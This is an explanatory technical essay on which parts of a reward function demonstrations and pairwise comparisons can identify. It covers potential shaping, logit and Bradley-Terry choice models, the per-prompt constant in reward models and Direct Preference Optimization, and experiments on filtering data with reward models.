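# Which parts of a reward function comparisons and demonstrations can identify

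## Rewards, behaviour and what it means to identify a reward

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and an agent with a higher total has done better. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, a programmer usually writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. In reward learning, a researcher instead starts with records of what a person did, or of which of two courses of action the person preferred, and tries to recover a reward function that accounts for them. Recovering a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons, which people make by judging pairs of examples of an agent's behaviour.

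Engineers infer rewards from demonstrations and comparisons because many tasks are easier to show or to judge than to score. Economists face a version of the same problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the examples of a labour economist trying to infer workers' utility function from their choices between job offers, and a health researcher trying to infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they weigh risk against benefit. Kang also proves that the economists' standard model of repeated choice and a popular version of inverse reinforcement learning are the same probabilistic model, so results from either field apply to the other.

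In both fields, more than one answer usually fits the data. A commuter who takes the same train every morning may enjoy the ride or may care only about reaching the office by nine, and a year of ticket records would look the same in both cases. A reward function is partially identified when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. Describing the size of that set and what its members have in common requires a precise account of agents, rewards and data.

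### States, steps and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state $s'$ is random. Its probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$, not on how the agent reached $s$, which is why the process is called "Markov". The triple $(s,a,s')$ is called a transition, or step, and the reward function assigns it a number $R(s,a,s')$. Some states are terminal, which means that an agent that reaches one stays there and receives zero reward from then on.

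Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, strictly between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions from a starting state, a fragment is any finite piece of one, and the return of either is its discounted total:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

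This example uses a deterministic task with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent begins in a state called Start, where it can choose *short* or *long*. The action *short* ends the task with a reward of 2. The action *long* gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state called Middle, where the agent can choose *finish*, which ends the task with a reward of 6, or *quit*, which ends it with a reward of 0. There are three trajectories from Start. *Short* has a return of 2, *long* then *finish* has a return of $0 + 0.5 \times 6 = 3$, and *long* then *quit* has a return of 0.

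A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, also known as the Q-function, is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

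The average is over the possible next states, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ picks in $s$.

An action's value therefore depends on what the agent does later. For an agent that always finishes, Middle has a value of 6, so *long* has a value of 3 at Start and is better than *short*. For an agent that tosses a coin at Middle, Middle has an expected value of only 3, so *long* has a value of 1.5 and *short* is better.

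In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest action value, assuming the agent also acts optimally afterwards. In the two-route task, it takes *long* and then *finish*. The symbols $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under optimal behaviour. The advantage of an action, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures how far it falls short of the best action in the same state. The advantages are −1 for *short*, −6 for *quit* and zero for *long* and *finish*.

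Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can earn the highest possible return from the starting state and still not be optimal, because it would act badly in a state it never visits. If *short* gave a reward of 5, one such policy would be to choose *short* at Start and *quit* at Middle. The distinction matters when learning from recordings, which contain nothing about Middle if the agent never goes there.

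Many authors let the reward depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. Skalse and Abate show that, in a single known environment, replacing $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But different rewards can have the same average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2. A change of this kind, which alters how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average for each state and action, is a successor redistribution. If the two outcomes stop being equally likely, the averages differ, which is why the definition of reward includes the next state.

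### Data as a function of the reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) models a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would learn from unlimited data. For example, $f$ might return the policy of an agent with this reward, or a table of how often a person prefers each trajectory to each other one. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer learns $f(R^*)$, and any other reward $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$ fits the data exactly as well.

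So $f$ sorts all reward functions into classes, and two rewards belong to the same class exactly when they produce the same output. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of $f$. The data identify the true reward completely if its class has one member. Otherwise they identify it only partially, narrowing the possibilities to the rewards in that class.

Suppose an observer of the two-route task learns the exact return of each of the three trajectories. There are four unknown rewards and three equations:

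$$r_{\text{short}} = 2, \qquad r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{finish}} = 3, \qquad r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quit}} = 0$$

The equations determine the reward for *short* uniquely, but the reward for *long* can be any number $t$. The rewards for *finish* and *quit* are then $6 - 2t$ and $-2t$. The class is therefore a line with one reward function for each $t$, and the original reward is at $t = 0$.

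Knowing how the members of a class are related is usually more useful than having a list of them. A data source identifies the reward up to a set of transformations when two rewards give the same data if and only if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. For the returns above, the transformations add $t$ to *long* and subtract $2t$ from both *finish* and *quit*.

These classes also let us compare data sources. Source $f$ is at least as informative as source $g$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Each class of $f$ then lies inside a class of $g$, and $f$ is strictly more informative if some class of $g$ contains more than one class of $f$. For example, exact returns are strictly more informative than the optimal policy alone. If the reward for *finish* were 10 instead of 6, the optimal policy would still be *long* and then *finish*, but the return of that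 route would rise from 3 to 5. Anyone who knows the three returns can work out the optimal policy, so rewards with the same returns always have the same optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove the general rule: if the output of $g$ can be computed from the output of $f$, then $g$ cannot be more informative than $f$.

Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked because each can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues give action values and the returns of whole trajectories as an example. Along the line of rewards above, the action value of *finish* changes with $t$ while the returns stay the same. Successor redistribution can change the return of an individual trajectory without changing any action value.

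Anything computed from a learned reward, such as an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, so it belongs in the same ranking. A data source is good enough for a given use if all the rewards within each of its classes give the same result for that use.

The framework requires the reward to determine the data completely, but an agent with two equally good actions may take either. If every reward is zero, for example, always going *short* is optimal, and so is always going *long*. The zero reward would then have to share a class with rewards that favour *short* and with rewards that favour *long*, although those two kinds of reward never produce the same behaviour, so "could have produced the same data" no longer sorts rewards into classes. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an optimal agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so its behaviour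 reveals any ties. They acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding, but say that its failure does little harm if the aim is only to compute a good policy, because the learned reward still won't make a bad action look optimal.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out the rewards that conflict with it. The remaining rewards form the feasible set, and identification is partial if this set has more than one member. For example, a single judgement that *long* then *finish* is at least as good as *short* becomes the constraint $r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{finish}} \ge r_{\text{short}}$. This definition applies even when there are ties or only a few answers. When the reward determines the data and the data are unlimited, the definition yields the same classes as that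 of Skalse and colleagues.

Lazzati and Metelli also complain that the earlier framework is qualitative. Under it, a data source fails for a given use if even one reward in the class leads to a different result, however slight the damage. The complaint is fair when a learned reward is about to be used, but it has less force when the question is what the data contain, because the class itself is the full answer and any single number would only summarise it. Skalse and Abate, who define such a number (the greatest distance between two rewards in a class), make much the same point about its limits.

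### Unlimited data and small samples

The definition of a class assumes unlimited data, which separates two kinds of ignorance about a reward. Suppose a slightly erratic agent takes *long* on 73 percent of its visits to Start. With a hundred recorded visits, we can estimate that figure to within about nine percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and with ten thousand, to within one. This kind of ignorance is estimation error, which shrinks toward zero as we collect more data.

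Suppose the agent's lapses depend only on the gap between the action values in a state. Every reward on the line above makes *long* worth 3 at Start and *short* worth 2, so they all predict that the agent chooses *long* 73 percent of the time. More visits to Start therefore can't help decide between them. Kang addresses identification before estimation because no estimator can distinguish two rewards that give the data the same distribution, however much data there is.

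The two are easy to confuse in practice because a learning algorithm always returns one reward function. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. The output may stabilise with more data, which can be mistaken for evidence that it is correct.

Results about the infinite-data limit establish the most that any method could learn from a data source, but not how quickly a method learns it. A source with finer classes may still be the worse choice for someone who can collect only five hundred labels. Skalse and colleagues leave the question of learning speed to future work. They also assume throughout that the observer knows the true rule linking reward to behaviour, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

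### Potential shaping

The line of rewards in the two-route task is a small case of a transformation that researchers first studied as a practical tool. Programmers often add bonus rewards to guide an agent while it learns, which is called reward shaping, but the bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose agent was learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

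In Klassen's toy version, each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A programmer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns $-1 + 3 = 2$, so one step forward and one step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$. The agent can repeat this forever and collect unlimited reward, so the 100 at the goal no longer matters.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Any numbers will do, except that terminal states must have potential zero. Then replace the reward by

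$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state and loses that bonus when it leaves, so riding in circles gains it nothing.

To prove that this preserves optimal policies, add up the changes along $n$ steps, each with its proper discount:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big]$$

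The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on down the line. Everything cancels except $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. With finitely many states the potentials cannot grow without bound, while $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards zero, so over a whole trajectory the first of these terms vanishes as well. What remains is

$$G'(\text{trajectory}) = G(\text{trajectory}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

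The correction depends only on the state where the agent starts. From any state $s$, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$. Every action value in $s$ also changes by that amount, so the best actions in $s$ are still the best and the optimal policies stay the same. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that shaping also preserves the ordering of all policies by return.

In the two-route task, suppose Middle has a potential of 4 and the other states have a potential of zero. The reward for *long* becomes $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, and the rewards for *finish* and *quit* each fall by 4. The table shows these rewards alongside the original ones and those from a more drastic shaping, in which each state's potential is its optimal value (3 for Start and 6 for Middle).

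| | Original reward | Potential of 4 at Middle | Potential equal to optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *short* | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| *long* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *finish* | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| *quit* | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Return of *short* | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Return of *long*, *finish* | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Return of *long*, *quit* | 0 | 0 | −3 |

With a potential of 4 at Middle, all three returns are unchanged. This is the point $t = 2$ on the line of rewards, and in general $t$ is $\gamma$ times the potential of Middle. Yet the two reward functions describe rather different agents, as in the example of the commuter on the train. Under the original reward, the long route is worth taking only for the reward at the end. Under the shaped reward, setting out on the long route is immediately as rewarding as the whole short route, and finishing it brings no special reward. Kang makes the general point that behaviour shows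 which actions look better than others in the same state, but does not directly show how much of their appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from the prospect of later reward.

If the potential equals the optimal value, the best action in each state has a reward of zero and every other action has a reward equal to its advantage, so an agent could behave optimally without looking ahead. For this reason, Klassen recommends using an estimate of the optimal value as the potential when the aim is to speed up learning. All three returns fall by 3, because Start now has a potential of 3. A potential at the starting state can therefore be detected from a source that reveals returns themselves, but not from one that reveals only differences between returns from Start.

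The proof fails without the condition on terminal states. If the end of the task has a potential of 8 and the reward after the end stays at zero, the return of *short* rises by $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, to 6. *Long* then *finish* reaches the end one step later, so its return rises by only $0.25 \times 8 = 2$, to 5, and *short* becomes the better route. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the optimal policy in a task that ends. In a task that never ends it is harmless, because a constant potential produces such a shift. In the two-route task, subtracting 3 from each of the four rewards lowers the long route's return more, because that route collects two rewards. *Short* then returns −1 and *long* then *finish* returns −1.5, so *short* becomes optimal.

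Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any transformation other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may lead to suboptimal policies. This condition matters for reward learning because the observer often knows the environment. Changing the reward for *finish* from 6 to 10 is neither shaping nor rescaling, but it leaves the optimal policy in this task unchanged. Optimal behaviour in one known environment therefore leaves more than shaping and scale undetermined. Somewhat noisy choices can reveal more about the reward. For one standard model of a noisy agent, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed environment identifies the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for steps the agent never takes.

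## Choices between single options: what fixes the zero and the unit

The simplest evidence about a reward comes from choices that end the task, such as a commuter choosing between the train and the car, or a reader choosing between two answers. Each option then has a single reward, which economists call its utility, so discounting and planning don't matter.

Even so, a perfectly consistent chooser would reveal only how they rank the options. If a commuter always prefers the train to the car and the car to the bus, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1. Real people don't always choose the same way, and how often they switch between two options is evidence of how far apart the utilities are.

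### Utility plus noise

In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest total

$$U_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed utility of option $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random term that takes a new value at each choice. Suppose the train has a utility of 2 and the car a utility of 1. On most mornings the commuter takes the train, but if the car's random term exceeds the train's by more than 1, the commuter drives.

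The psychologists L. L. Thurstone (in 1927) and R. Duncan Luce (in 1959) proposed early models of this kind, and the economist Daniel McFadden rebuilt them for economics in the 1970s. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's award, the psychologists treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden instead assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the random term covers whatever the analyst does not know about the person and the options.

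The algebra is the same under both readings, but the utilities describe different things. If 73 percent of recorded choices favour the train, the data could come from one person who takes it 73 percent of the time, or from a population in which 73 percent of people always take it. In the second case $v$ is the "representative" taste of the population and may not match any member's utility.

### From extreme-value noise to the logit formula

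Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, which gives no simple formula for choices among three or more options. McFadden instead assumed that the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel (type I extreme-value) distribution. The probability that a Gumbel term is at most $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, and the density looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail.

The choice probabilities follow in a few lines. Let $x$ be the total utility of option $i$. Option $i$ wins if every other option $j$ has a total below $x$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-v_j)})$ for each $j$. Multiply these probabilities together, multiply by the density of option $i$'s own total at $x$, and integrate over all values of $x$:

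$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{v_i - x}\, \exp\!\big(-S e^{-x}\big)\, dx, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

Substituting $u = e^{-x}$ turns this into $e^{v_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-Su}\,du$, and the integral equals $1/S$. So

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

This is the logit model. With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which A beats B with probability $\sigma(v_A - v_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The erratic agent in the two-route task fits this model. Its action values at Start differed by 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so it took *long* on 73 percent of its visits.

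With Gumbel noise, the largest of several such totals has the same kind of distribution, centred on $\log S$, according to a University of Chicago (2023) handout on these models. A choice among twenty options can therefore be treated as a choice between one option and the best of the other nineteen. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* gives the expected utility of the best option as $\log S$ plus Euler's constant (about 0.577).

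Luce derived the same formula without assuming a noise distribution. As Rodríguez explains in notes on the logit model, Luce required only that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If $w_i$ is the odds of choosing option $i$ over a fixed reference option, the choice probabilities on every menu must be proportional to the $w_i$, and setting $v_i = \log w_i$ gives the logit formula.

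Luce's requirement is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Stata's manual section *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates it with a commuter who drives with probability 2/3 and walks with probability 1/3. If a new bus line attracts a quarter of the trips, driving must remain twice as likely as walking, so their probabilities become 1/2 and 1/4.

The property lets an analyst studying how people choose among thousands of homes keep only the chosen home and a random sample of the others, and still estimate the utilities correctly, as McFadden shows. But it is sometimes false, as Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between the car and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model predicts a third of the trips for each option, but one would expect the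 car to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. If they do, fitting the model to the three-way choices will put the car's utility $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above that of either bus, although the choices between the car and the red bus alone put the gap at zero. The independence assumption fails here because whatever makes one bus unattractive on a given morning also makes the other unattractive.

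### Two changes that no choice reveals

Adding the same constant $c$ to every utility leaves every choice unchanged, because if $v_i + \varepsilon_i$ was larger than $v_j + \varepsilon_j$, then $v_i + c + \varepsilon_i$ is larger than $v_j + c + \varepsilon_j$. Choices therefore cannot identify the location of the utilities, their zero point. In the logit formula, the constant multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. The expected utility of the best option does rise by $c$, so choices between options cannot show how well off a person is with the menu as a whole.

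Multiplying every total by a positive number $k$ also changes no choice, because the largest total stays the largest. The new totals, $k v_i + k\varepsilon_i$, describe a person whose utilities and noise are both $k$ times as large. Choices therefore don't determine the scale of the utilities either, unless something else fixes the size of the noise.

Both arguments work for any noise distribution, and neither uses the amount of data. In the logit model, the scale ambiguity shows up as a trade-off with the inverse temperature $\beta$, a positive number that is larger when there is less noise:

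$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

The choice probabilities depend only on the product $\beta v_i$. A utility gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$ gives a choice probability of 0.881, and so does a gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that this parameter can exist even though the data do not identify it. A person has some definite level of noise, but their choices do not separate it from the strength of their preferences.

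Bierlaire also works out the extremes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely and the choices contain no information about utility. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person always picks the best option and we are back with the perfectly consistent commuter, whose choices reveal an order and nothing more. Sizes of gaps are recoverable only in between, and only because the model assumes a particular shape for the noise. (What remains when that shape is unknown is a separate problem.)

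### Normalisations, and comparing two datasets

An estimation program must return a single answer, so analysts fix the zero and the unit by convention. For the zero, they set one option's utility to 0 or require all the utilities to sum to 0. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recommendation to use the sum-to-zero rule because it minimises the variance of the estimates. The choice of rule doesn't change the gap between any two options' utilities. An option with a utility of 0 is level with the reference point, and one with a negative utility is below it, but neither value means that the option is worthless or harmful.

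The usual convention sets the unit by fixing the variance of the noise. In the standard logit model the variance is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.6, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. Other models use a variance of 1. The SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* notes that this difference alone makes logit coefficients larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.6}$. A utility gap in a fitted logit model is therefore measured in units of noise, much like a signal-to-noise ratio.

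This causes trouble when two datasets have different amounts of noise. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 88.1 percent of the time, while hurried raters do so 73.1 percent of the time. With the standard normalisation, the utility gap between A and B is 2 for the careful raters and 1 for the hurried ones. The hurried raters may care half as much about whatever makes A better, or they may have the same utilities as the careful raters and twice as much noise. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every choice, so collecting more choices of the same kind cannot show which is right.

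Ratios of coefficients within a dataset do not have this problem. Suppose a travel survey yields estimated utilities of −0.10 per extra minute and −0.50 per extra pound. The travellers are then willing to pay 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 pounds to save a minute. A second survey of travellers with the same tastes but twice the noise would yield −0.05 and −0.25, which also gives 0.20 pounds. Different ratios in the two surveys would point to a real difference in taste, if the logit model holds in both.

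Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, fix the unit in another way. They estimate how much a person cares about each of several qualities of a text or caption, and require these weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They can then also estimate the temperature $\tau$, the reciprocal of $\beta$, from the data. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with a temperature of 0.5 fit the same choices as weights of 1.4 and 0.6 with a temperature of 1, but only the first pair sums to one. This rule makes two people's weights comparable as shares, but it does not show whether one of them feels more strongly than the other about everything.

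### Two win rates predict a third

Once the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit, the logit model makes predictions that can fail. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.881. Inverting the logistic function gives the gaps:

$$v_A - v_B = \log\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1, \qquad v_B - v_C = \log\frac{0.881}{0.119} = 2$$

The gap between A and C must then be 3, so the model implies that A should beat C with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, even though the person has not yet compared them. With C set to zero, the utilities are 3, 2 and 0.

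The model makes this prediction because it has fewer unknowns than there are win rates. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ win rates among $n$ options but only $n - 1$ free utilities. That leaves one prediction to check for three options (three rates, two utilities) and 36 for ten options (45 rates, nine utilities).

With a thousand comparisons of each pair, the observed rate at which A beats C should, 95 percent of the time, be within about 1.7 percentage points of the predicted 0.953. A rate of 0.80 would rule out the model, along with a broad class of other models based on utility differences. Fang and colleagues explain that, whatever the shape of the noise, these models require A to beat C at least as often as the favored option wins in the more lopsided of the other two pairs, here 0.881. Normal noise fitted to the same two rates predicts 0.964, which a thousand comparisons per pair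 would often fail to distinguish from 0.953.

Similar options can also make the prediction fail. McFadden's generalisation of the logit model lets similar options have correlated noise terms, with an index of similarity between 0 and 1. Shared noise cancels when a person compares two similar options, so the same utility gap produces a more decisive preference. With an index of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 between two homes in one community has the same effect as a gap of 1 between unrelated homes. If A and B are such a pair and C is a home elsewhere, 2 units below B, then A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.881, as before. But the true gap from A to C is only 2.5, so A beats C with probability 0.924. An analyst who assumed independent noise would overestimate the difference between A and B by a factor of two, but could tell from the comparison of A with C that something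 was wrong.

The failure is clearest when preferences run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.731, then each of the three utility gaps would have to be 1. But the gaps must sum to zero, so no utilities can produce these preferences. A fitting program with equal data on each pair still returns equal utilities for all three options, and so predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair instead of 0.731.

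### Why the comparisons must connect the options

So far B has linked A and C. Suppose instead that people compare A only with B, and C only with D. The data determine $v_A - v_B$ and $v_C - v_D$, but each pair now has its own free constant, so we can add 100 to $v_A$ and $v_B$ alone without changing any predicted choice.

The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two options that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, there is a path of lines between any two options, and adding the gaps along the path gives the gap between them. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. Unlimited data on $n$ options in $m$ pieces therefore determine $n - m$ independent gaps. One more comparison between two pieces, repeated often enough, merges their constants into one.

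A graph can be connected without being dense. In a standard random-graph model with $n$ options, the graph is likely to be connected once each option is compared with somewhat more than $\log n$ others on average. For 10,000 options, that is a little over nine others each, or about 46,000 of the 50 million possible pairs. But estimation errors accumulate along a path. If the estimated gap across each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a gap inferred across ten links has a standard error of about 0.32.

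Small samples can also make the best-fitting utilities infinite. If A has beaten B in all twenty of their comparisons and nobody has compared A with anything else, raising A's utility always makes the record more probable, so no finite value fits best. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that finite best-fitting utilities exist, and are unique once the zero is fixed, exactly when every division of the options into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. This is a problem of estimation, since under the logit model B would eventually win if the comparisons continued. Analysts often add a penalty on large utilities to get a finite answer sooner, but the estimated gap between A and B then depends heavily on the penalty.

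When utility depends on measured qualities of an option, an analyst can use those qualities to relate options that nobody has compared. If each minute of travel lowers utility by the same amount everywhere, the analyst can learn about buses in Kent from comparisons of trains in Leeds. But the compared options need to differ in those qualities. Shen and colleagues prove that choices give no direct information about combinations of weights that have no effect on any compared pair. For instance, if both summaries in every pair are equally long, the choices don't show how much the person values brevity. Any figure the analyst reports for the weight on brevity comes from the prior or from the rule that the weights sum to one.

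### One free constant for every prompt

Developers of language models put the Bradley-Terry model to work on a very large scale. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and marks the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learns a score $r(x,y)$ for each pair of prompt and answer, by fitting

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

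Here each option is a prompt paired with an answer. Since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the comparison graph has at least one separate piece for each prompt. A dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves at least 100,000 constants free.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a geography question at 5 and 3, and two poems about autumn at 1 and −1. It predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair 88.1 percent of the time. A second reward model scores the geography answers at −5 and −7 and gives the poems the same scores as the first. The two models fit every within-prompt comparison equally well, but the first ranks both geography answers above both poems and the second ranks them below. Within-prompt comparisons therefore cannot show that the geography answers are better than the poems.

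Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave this ambiguity the form in which the language-model literature usually states it. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues' first lemma is that equivalent rewards produce the same distribution of preferences. The proof applies the earlier argument about adding a constant, one prompt at a time, because $f(x)$ cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. They treat the lemma as a known feature of this family of models.

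Their second lemma concerns what developers do with the reward. In the usual training objective, the language model's policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\tau$ sets the penalty for straying. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

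Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\tau}$, so the policy stays the same and the free constants are harmless for this use. Answering a prompt is a single-step task, and adding $f(x)$ is potential shaping with a potential of $-f(x)$ at the prompt and zero at the end.

Rafailov and colleagues then turn the ambiguity to advantage. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

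$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves an equivalent reward. Every class of equivalent rewards therefore includes one that we can write as a log ratio of two policies, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. The method fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the geography question, suppose $\tau = 1$ and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, and the log ratios are 0.57 and −1.43. The gap is still 2, as it was with scores of 5 and 3. The zero is now set so that $Z(x) = 1$, which is a normalisation like any other.

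The scale of the rewards matters more, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\tau$. If hurried annotators double the noise, the fitted gap for the geography question falls from 2 to 1, and the same penalty yields a policy that gives the better answer a probability of only 0.731, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. A developer who tunes $\tau$ by trial and error may correct for this without noticing.

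More recent statistical work states these results in terms of identification. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the analyst must either impose a normalisation or read the scores only as relative. They add that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the answers. Comparisons therefore can't identify the weight on a feature of the prompt alone, such as its length. Econometricians have long known of the same restriction. The Stata manual gives the example of a traveller's income, which is the same whichever option the traveller picks, so an analyst can estimate only how income changes the appeal of one option relative to another.

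*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses the difference in reward between two actions in the same state under both the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, so the free constant does not depend on the logistic curve. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not treat a raw score as an absolute utility.

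That advice covers choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, but developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers across many prompts. The free constants affect which answers this filtering keeps. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested what these constants contain. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six open reward models to select the top 30 percent of the pool. The selected answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

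Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then moved the zero for each prompt by generating twelve other answers, averaging their scores and subtracting that average from the scores of the original four. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected answers, and the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the raw offsets contained information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on them. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. A likely explanation is that one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to some prompts affects the level of its scores on others. This depends on how these networks generalise, and a different network with the same loss could have quite different offsets. Subtracting an average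 does not produce a neutral zero either, because it treats the typical answer to every prompt as equally good, which is a poor assumption for a pool in which some prompts received better answers than others.

In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski supplied the missing constants from human ratings. They trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. For the larger of the two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the answers selected by filtering by 0.118 points. The models without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 percent against 75.3), so a benchmark made only of such comparisons would have favoured the models that were worse at filtering.

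## Comparisons between whole or partial trajectories

A trajectory can contain hundreds of steps, but someone who prefers one trajectory to another compares them only as wholes. Under the usual model, these preferences are evidence about sums of rewards. This adds the difficulty of working out how much each step contributed to a sum.

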